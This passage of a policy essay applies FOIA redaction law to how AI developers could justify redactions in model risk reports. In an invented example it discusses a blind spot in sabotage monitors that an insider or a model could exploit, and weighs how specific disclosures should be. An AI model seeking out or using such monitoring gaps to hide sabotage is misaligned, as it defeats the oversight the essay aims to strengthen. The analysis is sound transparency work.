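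Sometimes even a general entry would reveal too much. FOIA courts then let a judge read sealed affidavits privately, but they want the agency to explain itself in public first. The D.C. Circuit established this order in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), which also gave rise to FOIA's most extreme form of refusal, in which an agency will neither confirm nor deny that records exist.

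In March 1975 several news organisations reported that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, supposedly a private research ship, belonged to the US government and had taken part in a secret operation. Later stories said that the CIA had tried to persuade the media not to publish. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for its records of those contacts. The agency gave what lawyers now call a Glomar response, saying that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any such records, because the answer would show whether it had an interest in the ship.

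The trial judge read two sealed affidavits, refused to order an index and ruled for the CIA. The D.C. Circuit reversed. It agreed that a judge might have to read secret affidavits without the requester's lawyer present, since an agency that will not admit to having documents cannot hand them over for inspection. But the CIA first had to explain in public, in as much detail as possible, why it could not confirm or deny having the records, and Phillippi had to have a chance to challenge that explanation. The CIA would have to index any records it had only if its refusal to confirm or deny failed.

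By then the government's own disclosures in a Los Angeles tax case had forced it to drop its refusal to confirm any involvement with the ship. It now argued publicly, through the president's national security adviser, that naming the agencies involved would reveal the programme's purpose. Phillippi could at least dispute that argument, which she could not have done had it appeared only in a sealed affidavit. She lost in 1981, when the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA did not require the CIA to disclose the documents, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1981).

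In *Connell v. CIA*, the ACLU of D.C. calls the Glomar response "a tempting opportunity for abuse" and complains that the CIA has used it more and more. The ACLU was litigating against the CIA, so it is hardly neutral, but the temptation is real because an agency that gives a Glomar response defeats the whole request without having to explain why the contents of any record are exempt.

AI developers seldom need a Glomar response, because nobody can compel them to answer. A company that does not want to disclose whether it tested a model for some dangerous ability can leave the subject out. Publicly refusing to confirm or deny the testing, and giving reasons, would be better. The order of steps in *Phillippi* is more directly useful. A developer that plans to justify a redaction privately to an outside reviewer should first publish as full a justification as it safely can, so that critics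 can suggest questions for the reviewer.

### An invented example

The following page comes from a fictional risk report and has four redactions. The model and the company are also fictional.

> We gave the model 200 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It answered [REDACTED] percent correctly. We would add stronger safeguards at a score of 60 percent. [REDACTED], a contractor and virologist, wrote the questions and graded the answers. On our own systems, automated monitors check the model's actions for signs of sabotage, except [REDACTED]. We trained this model with [REDACTED] times as much computing power as its predecessor. The predecessor showed no capacity for serious sabotage, and we do not think the increase has changed that. We judge the risk of catastrophic harm from the model to be very low.

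An index for this page can use most of the fields from *King*, with the developer's permitted grounds for redaction in place of FOIA's exemptions. It also needs a materiality field, which FOIA lacks, to record whether the redacted passage would change a competent reader's view of the report's conclusions. A FOIA requester is entitled to trivial records as well as important ones, so for most exemptions the court need not consider how much a passage matters. People read a risk report to decide whether to believe its conclusions, so a single redaction that hid the weakest step in the argument would trouble them more than many harmless ones.

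FOIA courts consider something similar to materiality when they weigh privacy against the public interest. In Cynthia King's case, the D.C. Circuit thought her biography might have considerable public value, but it let the FBI withhold the names because she had not shown how they would matter to the book. King had to prove the importance of information she could not see. A materiality field would put that burden on the developer, which has the information.

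Here is an entry for the gap in monitoring that is too vague:

> Security-sensitive details of our monitoring systems, redacted to protect public safety.

This would fit a trivial exception or a near-total failure of monitoring, and a reader cannot tell which. The next version has the opposite fault:

> The monitors do not read commands that the model sends through the overnight build server, where we switched off logging in May.

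Anyone who wanted to misuse the model inside the company would now know where to do it. If the report later became training data, so might a future model. An adequate entry would be something like this:

> The third redaction on page 41 removes 14 words that name one kind of internal activity the monitors do not read. We redacted them on cybersecurity grounds because an employee or intruder who knew which activity it was could use it to hide sabotage or theft, and we do not expect to close the gap before November. The activity makes up less than 3 percent of the model's internal use. The redaction is material because we might not detect sabotage there, so our conclusion for this activity depends on the model's test results and not on monitoring.

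A critic could use this entry to ask why the repair will take until November, check in the next report whether it happened, and examine the tests more closely. They might also doubt that 3 percent is reassuring, since the risk may be concentrated in one kind of activity, as it was in Anthropic's internal traffic. The entry confirms to an attacker that a gap exists, but the word "except" on the page had already revealed that.

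Adequate entries for the other three redactions could be shorter:

| Redaction | Description | Ground | Harm from disclosure | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, one number | A percentage below 60, and closer to 60 than to the previous model's score | Public safety | People seeking a biological weapon could compare exact scores to choose the most helpful model | Yes. Our rating for biological risk depends mainly on this test, and the margin is small |
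| Contractor's name, two words | A virologist with 15 years of laboratory experience who has never been our employee and owns none of our shares | Personal privacy | People who want the questions or the expertise could harass or threaten the contractor | No. The description covers what a reader needs to judge the grading |
| Computing ratio, one number | A figure between 2 and 10 | Trade secret | A competitor could estimate how much of our progress came from computing power and how much from better methods | Yes. The larger the increase, the less the previous model's results prove about this one |

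The entry for the test score is adequate, but the redaction may still be wrong. In *King*, the D.C. Circuit ruled only on whether the FBI had explained itself, not on whether it had classified the information properly. Here a critic could reply that a malicious user can learn which model is most helpful by trying several, so the exact score would add little. If the developer has no good answer, it ought to release the score. If the entry had said only "public safety", the critic would have had no specific claim to dispute.

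Materiality can depend heavily on the description, as it does with the contractor's name. If the virologist had been a former employee with shares in the company, a reader would have reason to doubt the grading, and "no" would be the wrong answer. The ground for the redaction could also be a problem, because Anthropic's policy allows redactions for personal privacy but SB 53 does not list privacy as a separate ground. In a document that SB 53 covers, the developer would have to rely on public safety or on a law that protects the name.

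Giving a range for the computing ratio is a simple case of releasing the harmless part of a sensitive fact, and it gives readers part of what they need. But the range is still wide. Someone might accept the argument based on the previous model if the developer had doubled its computing power and reject it after a tenfold increase, so the "yes" in the last column is a fair warning.

### Boilerplate, cost and omissions

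One objection is that people who have to write many justifications will soon write the same one every time. Federal agencies do this. Royce Lamberth, who as a government lawyer had helped defend the FBI's coded index in the King case, later reviewed such indexes as a federal judge in Washington. In 2012 he ordered the Federal Communications Commission to amend an index and declaration because they relied on "conclusory assertions", according to the Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index*, a digest of rulings. In a suit by the Stonehill estate against the CIA, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), with Lamberth again presiding, found "conclusory and boilerplate" justifications for fifteen documents. The CIA had also withheld nineteen others in full although they were already public, and had not acknowledged that the plaintiff had filed versions of them with the court.

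The index helped somewhat in the Stonehill case. Because its entries were in writing and referred to numbered documents, the judge could see that they were empty and order the CIA to produce the nineteen public documents, with a new index for any remaining redactions. But the case began in 2020, and the order came more than half a century after *Vaughn*. An AI developer's index would probably get worse faster if nobody had the power to reject a bad entry. The materiality field would help a little, because a developer who answers "yes" has to name the conclusion affected. But a developer could still mark every redaction "not material", and only someone with the full text could show that this was false.

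The work of preparing an index is a better objection for agencies than for developers. LLRX's *FOIA Facts* (2003), a column on a legal research site, calls preparing an adequate index "time consuming and labor intensive" and says that FOIA offices nearly always lack money and staff. In *Williams Mullen v. United States Army Criminal Investigation Command*, the Army had released more than 41,000 pages, about 23,763 of which it had redacted or withheld in full. In cases this large, courts sometimes accept an index covering only a sample of the documents.

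A risk report is far shorter, and the company knows from the start that it will publish it. The employee who decides on a redaction can write the entry at the same time, while the reason is fresh. An agency often has to reconstruct its reasons long afterwards, when a requester sues. Writing the entries can also help staff catch mistaken redactions. LLRX advises agencies to have an expert reread the documents before filing an index, because staff often withhold clearly releasable text by accident. An AI company's staff presumably make similar mistakes, and if an employee cannot think of a harm to put in the entry, the redaction is probably a mistake.

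Security may be a more serious concern than staff time, because entries that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. President Reagan's 1982 classification order, which the D.C. Circuit discussed in *King*, covered information that could do damage "in the context of other information". An attacker might combine the size of one gap, the repair date of another and the location of a third. Before publication, somebody should read the whole index as an attacker would and make some entries less precise. Readers would lose some detail, but much less than if the report had no index.

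Omissions are the hardest problem because an index can list only what someone removed from a document, not what nobody wrote down. FOIA only partly solves this, even though agency records usually exist before anyone requests them. A requester can challenge the agency's search, but the Department of Justice's guide cites rulings that speculation alone about further documents is not enough. Gaps are easier to prove in a numbered series. In *McGehee v. Department of Justice* (2011), which the guide also cites, a judge declined to rule fully for the FBI partly because its index lacked specific information about missing pages.

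If developers had to follow a fixed list of contents, readers could spot omissions in a risk report much as page numbers let them spot missing pages. For example, every report might have to give a result for each test named in the company's safety framework and state where each safeguard was running. A developer that left out an answer would have to supply it or write an index entry for it. The index could also list documents that the developer relied on but withheld entirely, such as the extra material on dangerous autonomy that Anthropic gave METR in 2025.

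None of this would cover facts the developer does not know. Anthropic could not have indexed the fault in its biological weapons filters in February 2026, although a rule requiring it to check every platform before publication might have led it to find the fault.

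## Releasing the harmless part of a sensitive passage

An agency with a good reason to remove ten words might remove the whole page, and a Vaughn index may not reveal this because the listed reason is sound for those ten words. FOIA therefore requires agencies to release the harmless text around a secret. Since 2016, agencies have also usually had to show that releasing the secret itself would do harm.

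### Separating exempt text from the rest

In its guidance, the Department of Justice reminds agencies that the statute requires them to provide "any reasonably segregable portion of a record" after deleting the exempt portions. This duty, which lawyers call segregability, applies to every exemption, including the one for national security. The Department also cites the rule from *Mead Data Central* that "the focus of the FOIA is information, not documents", so an agency cannot withhold a whole memo merely because it contains a secret. It can withhold harmless text only if that text is "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt text.

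According to the Department of Justice, the agency must also mark how much it deleted and under which exemption, and must do so at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. It may omit the marking only if the marking would do harm. Under FOIA, Anthropic would have had to mark the length of its deletion in appendix 7.7 and the reason for it, and to give separate justifications for removing the title and the text.

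An agency usually shows that it has done this work by filing, along with its index, a sworn statement that an official reviewed the records line by line. Such a statement is easy to make and hard to disprove. The court in *Mead Data Central* asked for an estimate of how much of a document is not exempt and how that material is spread through it. This is more useful because a requester can compare the estimate with what the agency released.

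Harmless text can be inseparable from exempt text for two different reasons, and the Department of Justice lists a 2010 case for each. In *Covington v. McLeod*, the D.C. Circuit found that editing grand jury material would cost the agency a lot and leave documents "with little informational value". In *Elliott v. USDA*, the trial court concluded that no part of a set of blueprints was safe to release. The court had to decide whether any part could be released even though the requester had not raised the question.

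Courts do reject claims that are too broad. The FBI tried to withhold two entire files to protect confidential sources and investigative techniques. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to let it withhold the files whole and told it to look again for parts it could release, as the court recounted in *Property of the People v. Department of Justice* (2022). After that review, the D.C. Circuit (2023) agreed that the FBI could withhold the rest.

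FOIA requires an agency to release what remains of a secret passage after deleting the exempt words, but not to write a harmless summary of the passage. A developer is still writing its report when it decides what to hide, so it can replace a passage with a harmless summary as well as cut it. It therefore has less excuse than an agency for claiming that harmless and harmful text cannot be separated.

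### Proof of harm

Congress passed the FOIA Improvement Act in 2016 because agencies were using exemptions to withhold records whose release would have harmed nobody. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. As *Jason Leopold v. DOJ* explains, this harm requirement applies to every exemption except Exemption 3, which covers information that other statutes make secret.

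The leading decision on this standard is *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (D.C. Circuit, 2021), in which news organisations sought records about FBI agents who posed as journalists. The court required the government to identify the harm from disclosure and link it to the specific information withheld. To withhold internal discussions, the government must explain how disclosure "would", not just "could", make such discussions worse. It may group similar records but must show the harm for each group.

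The FBI used two paragraphs to justify withholding all its internal deliberations. They predicted that staff would be less candid if their drafts and opinions might become public. The court noticed that the official who signed them, David Hardy, had sworn to almost the same thing in another case in 2008, long before the new requirement existed. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which the government had written several pages about redactions to two records totalling four pages.

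The court found that the government had not adequately shown harm from releasing a draft report by the Justice Department's inspector general, draft slides that described existing policy, or a form on which the FBI had corrected factual errors in the draft report. The form had separate blanks for the location of each error, the fact and the correction, so it seemed to leave no room for opinions that might need protection. A developer could similarly put hazardous specifics in separate fields of its drafts, which would make later redactions much smaller.

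The government did better with emails in which FBI Director James Comey and senior officials discussed how to answer public criticism of undercover tactics, because the court thought the harm was obvious from the context. According to the Department of Justice, the trial judge also found the government's remaining declarations sufficient in June 2022 and ruled in its favour. The requirement may therefore do more to improve the government's explanations than to get text released.

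AI developers could easily make the FBI's argument about candour, since staff who expect publication may write less frankly about a model's dangers. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every sentence in a risk report, so developers can't use it to decide which sentences to remove.

### "Commercially sensitive"

The harm requirement matters a great deal for FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. Many courts used to decide whether information was confidential by asking whether disclosure would cause its owner substantial competitive harm.

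The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a request for the amounts that individual grocery stores had taken in food stamps. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the Court ruled that information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. SCOTUSblog reports that the vote was 6–3.

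An AI developer would pass this test easily. If a requester asked an agency for its copy of an unredacted risk report, the developer would need to show little more than that it kept the redacted passages private and that the agency had promised to do the same. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a law review essay, criticizes the ruling for helping firms hide damaging information. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the ruling could also have a benefit, because firms might give the government more information if they trusted it to keep their secrets.

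The request in *Argus Leader* predated the 2016 Act, so the Supreme Court did not consider foreseeable harm. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considered it three years later. The science writer Charles Seife had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records about a Sarepta Therapeutics drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The agency's reviewers had unanimously recommended against approval, and a senior official had overruled them. The FDA released about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the reports on two clinical studies of the same twelve patients.

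In *Seife v. FDA*, the FDA and Sarepta argued that the exemption protects confidentiality itself, a reading that a federal trial court in California had already accepted. Judge Chin (2022), writing for the Second Circuit, rejected it because disclosure always ends confidentiality, so the harm requirement would add nothing under that reading. The agency had to show harm to Sarepta's commercial or financial interests.

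Seife still lost. A Sarepta executive explained in detail how competitors could use the redacted material to design studies of similar drugs, run trials against Sarepta's drug and predict the company's next research. Seife's own expert conceded that some of the material had "small incremental value to competitors". The court did not ask Sarepta to quantify the harm, and it would not weigh the harm against the benefit to public health.

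The two rulings would treat an AI company's label differently:

| Information a developer calls commercially sensitive | If confidentiality is enough (*Argus Leader*) | If the agency must also show commercial harm (*Seife*) |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power went into training | Withheld | Probably withheld, because a rival could use it to plan its own training |
| How training discouraged a model from writing down harmful thoughts | Withheld | Probably withheld, if the company explains how a rival would use it |
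| The failure of a safeguard that the company has since repaired | Withheld, if it counts as commercial | Doubtful, unless the company can show more than embarrassment |

The third row depends partly on what "commercial" means. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that information is commercial if it is an object of commerce or has commerce as its subject. The court ordered the release of federal contractors' reports on the make-up of their workforces. A requester could argue that an account of a failed safeguard is about safety, not trade. The developer would answer that the model is its product. Nobody has tested this argument on an AI risk report.

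Under *Seife*, a small commercial harm can justify hiding a passage of great public importance. In this respect *Seife* is worse for readers than the rule in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which weighed commercial harm against public benefit.

### Harmless pieces that combine

Government lawyers call the idea that harmless facts can be dangerous together the mosaic theory, and they have used it to withhold information that looks trivial. To justify a redaction in this way, an agency or a developer needs four things to be true:

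1. The fact reveals little on its own.
2. An adversary has, or could get, certain other facts.
3. Together, the facts reveal something that the adversary would not otherwise know.
4. That knowledge would cause a harm that the exemption is meant to prevent.

Harmless pieces of information can sometimes be combined to reveal something sensitive, an idea known as the mosaic theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), Judge Williams recounted a 1982 article by FBI director William Webster about "Operation Mosaic", a test the FBI ran to study how people might use seemingly innocuous information released under FOIA. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) considers the idea uncontroversial as a fact about the world. The disputes begin when a government uses it to argue for secrecy.

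David Pozen examined those disputes in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that the theory was essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could falsify, which invited abuse and excessive secrecy. The problem lies mainly in the second and third premises. An agency can refuse to name the other facts by saying that naming them would complete the picture, so a requester cannot show that those facts don't exist or that they reveal nothing when combined. Nor does it help to show that the withheld fact is trivial by itself. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

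The usual reply is that judges are poorly placed to do this. In a law review note on FOIA after the September 11 attacks, Anderson argued that courts should defer to law enforcement agencies, as the D.C. Circuit had recently done. An agency often knows more than a judge about what its adversaries have already learned. That knowledge supports some deference on the second premise, but it does not show that the pieces fit together.

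The risk that requesters will piece records together also cannot justify withholding every record that might help them do so. The FBI once had a policy of withholding all the records it had created in the previous 25 years while processing requests for investigative files. It feared that requesters could use them to work out when an answer of "no records" concealed an informant or a classified matter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the policy as inconsistent with FOIA, and the FBI responded with a narrower one.

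A developer could test its own mosaic claims. Before redacting a harmless-looking fact, it could give the draft with the fact included, along with its earlier publications, to someone who did not know the secret, or to an AI model, and ask them to work out the secret. If they failed, the developer would have little reason to remove the fact. Success would be good evidence for the redaction, and the developer could report the result without revealing how the facts combine to reveal the secret.

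### Rewriting the sample page

The page from an invented risk report in the previous section had four redactions: a test score, a contractor's name, a gap in monitoring and a computing ratio. The contractor's qualifications can replace the name, but the other three need more thought.

The developer would add safeguards if the model answered 60 percent of 200 virology questions correctly. If it answered 57 percent, the report could give a range of 55 to 60 percent. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so a reader would lose almost no information. The developer should also disclose that the margin extends past 60, since this casts doubt on its decision not to add safeguards. The margin of error also weakens the case for hiding the exact score. If a difference of two or three points barely distinguishes one model from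 another, it will not help a malicious user choose between them, so the foreseeable harm from disclosing the score is slight.

A range is narrow enough if a reader would draw the same conclusion at both ends. The developer's range for its computing ratio, 2 to 10, is too wide by this standard. If the true figure is 3, a range of 2 to 4 might be narrow enough. If publishing even that range would help a rival, the developer could run the sabotage tests on the new model and publish the results, so that its conclusion no longer depended on the ratio.

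For the monitoring system, the developer can replace the method with its result, and the name of the weakness with its severity and repair status:

> Automated monitors check the model's actions for signs of sabotage. In a trial, they caught 46 of the 50 attempts our staff planted. They do not cover one kind of activity, which makes up less than a tenth of internal use. A model could use this activity to alter some of our code unnoticed, but it could not reach the model weights. We expect to close the gap by November.

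Readers would still want to know whether the people who built the monitors had seen the planted attempts in advance. The answer would not help an attacker, so the developer has no security reason to omit it. The sentence about severity is riskier to release, because an intruder could learn from it what the gap would let them do. Without it, though, readers could not tell whether the gap is a nuisance or a serious danger.

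In the adequate index entry in the previous section, the activity made up less than 3 percent of internal use. An employee who could see a breakdown of that use might find only one activity of that size, which would reveal the gap. Several activities might fit "less than a tenth." Here the mosaic argument justifies the vaguer number because the developer can name the other piece of information and the person who has it.

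### Reporting tests for chemical and biological weapons

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon are harder to describe safely, because a realistic question may contain part of a recipe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most of the criteria call for harmless details, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the margin of error, how human experts scored and what score would suggest a dangerous ability.

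STREAM also calls for an example question with a sample answer, redacted if necessary. In the standard's illustration, the question asks for a laboratory protocol to enhance a trait of a pathogen, with the trait and the pathogen blanked out. Markers in the answer describe what was removed, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. A note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test requires a detailed plan rather than a remembered fact, while an attacker learns very little.

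Developers have often left out such harmless details. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring. None included an example question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so generally that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. Google DeepMind reported its model's scores but not those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The experts' scores would not help an attacker, so security cannot explain why they were left out. Reporting may have improved since then.

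The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has given similar advice. Its *Issue Brief* recommends publishing an example question with details such as the name of the virus removed. It also suggests that a report might give the number of hours spent on a technique for drawing out a model's abilities if the technique is too sensitive to describe. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for a network of government AI institutes, recommends describing how evaluators built and checked a secret set of questions, possibly with synthetic examples.

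The Frontier Model Forum also notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because a test that the model failed gives attackers less to use, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. But if developers followed this advice consistently, a sparse report would suggest that the model had the ability, which might be useful to both the public and attackers.

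### When the detail is the evidence

A substitute is enough when readers need to know how large or serious something is, but not when they need to judge whether the developer interpreted the evidence correctly, because the substitute already contains that interpretation. Suppose a model deleted a file during a test. Readers may need to see the exact commands it ran and what it wrote beforehand to tell whether it was confused or hiding its tracks. A report that calls the incident "minor" gives them the developer's conclusion but no way to check it. Any shortened account of the incident that Anthropic redacted in full in August 2026 could have the same problem.

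A low score on a weapons test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. The number of hours they spent shows their effort but not their skill. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes only sensitive details could fully show that the testers did the job well.

The same thing happens with commercial secrets. In August 2026 a federal court allowed the government to withhold Tyson's emissions data and its method of accounting for them, according to law.co's summary of *Environmental Working Group v. FSIS*. The court considered the data and method the foundation of the product's development. A sceptic would also need them to check Tyson's emissions figures, and no range or summary could replace them.

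A developer can test a proposed substitute by asking whether a competent critic could use it to argue against the report's conclusion. A critic who reads that the virology score was between 55 and 60 percent, with a margin of error that extends past 60, can argue that the developer should already have added safeguards. A critic could not make that argument from the word "minor" alone.

If no substitute passes, someone outside the company has to read the original. STREAM lets a developer omit a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. Readers would have a second opinion on the hidden text but would still have to trust whoever gave it.

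## Private inspection by a judge

A detail that is too dangerous to publish but necessary for judging a claim can be shown to a single trusted reader. In a FOIA lawsuit that reader can be the judge, who reads the withheld text privately and decides whether the agency may keep it secret. This practice, called *in camera* review, is older than FOIA. *In Camera Inspections under the Freedom of Information Act*, a law review comment from the 1970s, cites an 1883 English case involving the German chemical company now called BASF. Courts therefore have long experience handling industrial secrets this way.

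### How judges got the power

In 1971 Representative Patsy Mink and 32 other members of Congress sued for documents about the environmental hazards of an underground nuclear test. In *Mink v. EPA* (1971), the D.C. Circuit told the trial judge to read the documents privately and look for parts that no exemption covered. The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Environmental Protection Agency v. Mink* (1973). It held that FOIA did not let a judge search classified documents for harmless passages. A judge could check whether officials had followed the right procedure when they classified a document, but not whether its contents deserved protection. The Court allowed judges to inspect unclassified memoranda, as long as the agency first had a chance to justify withholding them by other means.

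Congress overturned the ruling the next year. Its 1974 amendments let judges examine records privately under any of the nine exemptions, and required classified information to be "in fact properly classified". According to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that posted declassified papers from the dispute, President Gerald Ford wanted to sign the bill. Concern about leaks, shared by his chief of staff Donald Rumsfeld, and legal arguments from government lawyers including Antonin Scalia persuaded him not to. Ford proposed that judges examine records only if the other evidence failed to show that the classification was reasonable. Congress refused, and on 17 October 1974 he vetoed the bill as "unconstitutional and unworkable". The House overrode the veto by 371 votes to 31 and the Senate by 65 to 27.

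The members of Congress who negotiated the final text made one concession to Ford by writing in their report that they expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit about why a record was classified. Judges have cited that phrase for decades, which has weakened the amendments somewhat.

### What happens in an inspection

The agency first files its public index and sworn statements, and the judge decides whether these show that the withheld text is clearly exempt. If they do not, the judge can choose to order better statements, let the requester seek evidence from the agency, or read the text. According to the Department of Justice, when an index is inadequate, courts often order a more detailed one and sometimes inspect the text instead. However, the Ninth Circuit warned in *Wiener* that inspection was not an acceptable substitute for an adequate index.

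The agency gives the judge the unredacted records, sometimes with a secret affidavit or index that explains the redactions more fully than the public version. Officials may also testify in private. The requester and the requester's lawyer cannot attend, and the judge's clerks may need security clearances to help. In the D.C. Circuit, a judge who relies on a secret affidavit must explain why and share as much of it as possible with the requester. The Department of Justice has advised agencies not to offer such affidavits "indiscriminately", since the requester cannot respond to them.

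After reading the unredacted text, the judge can uphold the redactions, order the agency to release some or all of the text, or demand a better explanation. The published ruling must justify the result without revealing the secret, which can make the ruling hard to use. In *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense* (1991), a case about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, Judge Louis Oberdorfer admitted that his discussion of certain documents was "necessarily vague and possibly cryptic". A ruling on an AI risk report could still state whether each redaction was justified and whether it was material.

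In *Vaughn*, one of the D.C. Circuit's worries about private inspection was that no opponent takes part. Seven years later the same court argued that inspection probably makes a FOIA case more adversarial, because the judge can compare the agency's description with the text. That argument holds when the description is false, but a judge is less likely to notice a flaw that only an expert critic would see, such as a weapons test that was too easy to fail.

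### When a judge should look

The later argument comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Allen v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980). Mark Allen, who was researching the murder of President Kennedy, had asked the CIA for a 15-page document about Lee Harvey Oswald's activities in Mexico City shortly before the assassination. The CIA eventually released parts of it. The trial judge accepted the agency's reasons for withholding the rest but did not read it himself, and the D.C. Circuit ordered him to do so. The court listed six considerations for judges deciding whether to read withheld material, and most of them also favour inspecting a redacted risk report.

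| Consideration | In Allen's case | For a redacted risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection would save time | The document had 15 pages and the CIA's two affidavits had 14 | Usually true, because the redactions are short |
| The public explanation is conclusory | The CIA mostly repeated the legal standard and argued that more detail would reveal the secret | True of a bare placeholder such as appendix 7.7 |
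| There is evidence of bad faith | The court did not rely on any | Depends on the developer |
| The parties dispute what the text contains | Allen thought other documents had already disclosed it | Likely, because critics can only guess |
| The agency agrees to inspection | The CIA agreed, though Allen objected | Anthropic already shows full text to reviewers it selects |
| The public interest is strong | Allen wanted to know whether the CIA had obstructed the investigation or played a part in the murder | Strong if the passage bears on catastrophic risk |

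Private inspection does not help a judge resolve a dispute about what a rule means. The D.C. Circuit ordered the CIA to release a document's filing and routing instructions without first having a judge inspect them, because the exemption for internal personnel rules plainly did not cover them. If a developer redacted a passage from a document under SB 53 to honour a private contract, a court would likewise need to interpret the statute rather than read the passage.

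### Deference

A judge who reads a classified document may still defer to the agency. Judge Oberdorfer explained that courts in the D.C. Circuit consider themselves poorly qualified to second-guess national security judgements. Without contrary evidence, they require little more than a logical rationale. He found that the Defense Department had mostly met this "lenient standard" because its files on the rescue mission could help hostile groups defeat a future one.

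Contrary evidence made a difference, however. The requester, the journalist R. Scott Armstrong, submitted four volumes of published material that he expected to overlap with the secret files. The department argued that he had to match each published fact to an identical one in a particular document, which he could not do without seeing the documents. Oberdorfer told the department to make the comparison. It then had to explain, for example, why it was still withholding code names that former senior officials had published in their books. Critics of a risk report could help an inspector in the same way by collecting what former employees and earlier reports have disclosed.

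AI developers have a weaker claim to deference than the Defense Department. They know more than a judge about their models and how an attacker might exploit a security gap. But Congress has never asked courts to trust companies that may profit from a redaction the way it asked them to trust agencies on classified information. An inspector might reasonably give much more weight to a developer's prediction of what an attacker could do with a passage than to its opinion that readers don't need it.

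### A cleared expert for the Iran files

By its later phase, Armstrong's lawsuit covered about 2,000 documents with more than 14,000 pages, too many for one judge to read. The Washington Post, which had made the request for him in 1981, dropped out because of the expense, but Armstrong carried on. Judge Oberdorfer's clerks would have needed time-consuming security clearances before they could help. The Defense Department offered to prepare a random sample, but Oberdorfer declined, partly because he doubted that the government should choose the sample and partly because he thought random selection did not suit these files.

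In January 1988 Oberdorfer appointed Kenneth Bass as special master, an option that *Vaughn* had suggested for very large collections. Bass, a lawyer, had held top-secret clearance as the Justice Department's counsel for intelligence policy. He was to read the files, select a representative sample, and summarise the arguments that each side had made or could make. The summary partly made up for Armstrong's absence, because Bass could raise objections that Armstrong might have raised had he seen the text. Oberdorfer forbade Bass to recommend a result.

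The Defense Department asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the appointment, but the court refused in *In re United States Department of Defense* (1988). It approved of using a master where there are too many classified documents for the judge and a clerk to examine, the alternatives have serious problems, and the judge still makes the decision. The court also cited another appeals court's warning that the government might choose documents on which its claims were strongest. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented because he thought the appointment was premature and that Oberdorfer should first have tried options less intrusive on national security.

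Bass chose 28 documents and grouped the disputes into five categories, such as "open secrets" that anyone could work out from official statements and common sense. He hoped that a ruling on each category would settle most of the remaining files. The exercise led the department to release the transcript of a background press conference, which made up one whole category. The department also conceded that many documents lacked required classification markings and agreed to correct all 2,000. Oberdorfer ordered it to give better reasons for withholding information in four documents.

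But he issued that order in 1991, a decade after the request, and the case continued into 1992, when the department was contesting Bass's fees (*Washington Post v. U.S. Dept. of Defense*, 1992). An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, so a master would have to be ready before a dispute began.

### Sampling

A judge can also read less by inspecting only some of the redactions. In the D.C. Circuit's *Bonner v. United States Department of State* (1991), the journalist Raymond Bonner sought records on American relations with the Philippines. The State Department had withheld all or part of 1,776 documents. The two sides agreed that Bonner would choose 63 of the partly redacted documents and the department would justify its redactions in those.

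While preparing the index, the department decided it could now release 19 of the 63 documents in full, so it left them out of the index. The trial judge reviewed the other 44 and ruled for the department, but the D.C. Circuit sent the case back. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, explained that the 19 documents represented similar ones that the department was still withholding, so the department had to show that its original redactions had been proper. Releasing a document later did not prove that the original redactions were a mistake, because a secret can become harmless with time. But if the trial judge found too many mistakes, the department would have to process all the remaining documents again. The court had previously called an error rate of 25 percent "unacceptably high". If the original redactions in all 19 documents had been wrong, the rate would have been 30 percent.

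An AI developer could distort a sample in the same way by restoring its worst redactions as soon as an inspector selected them. The inspector should therefore finalize the list of selected redactions first and count any restored passage as an error, unless the developer can show that the redaction was justified when made.

The strength of a clean sample depends on its size. Suppose that a share *p* of all redactions is improper and an inspector picks *n* of them at random from a much larger number. The chance that all *n* are proper is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, set that chance to 5 percent:

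(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

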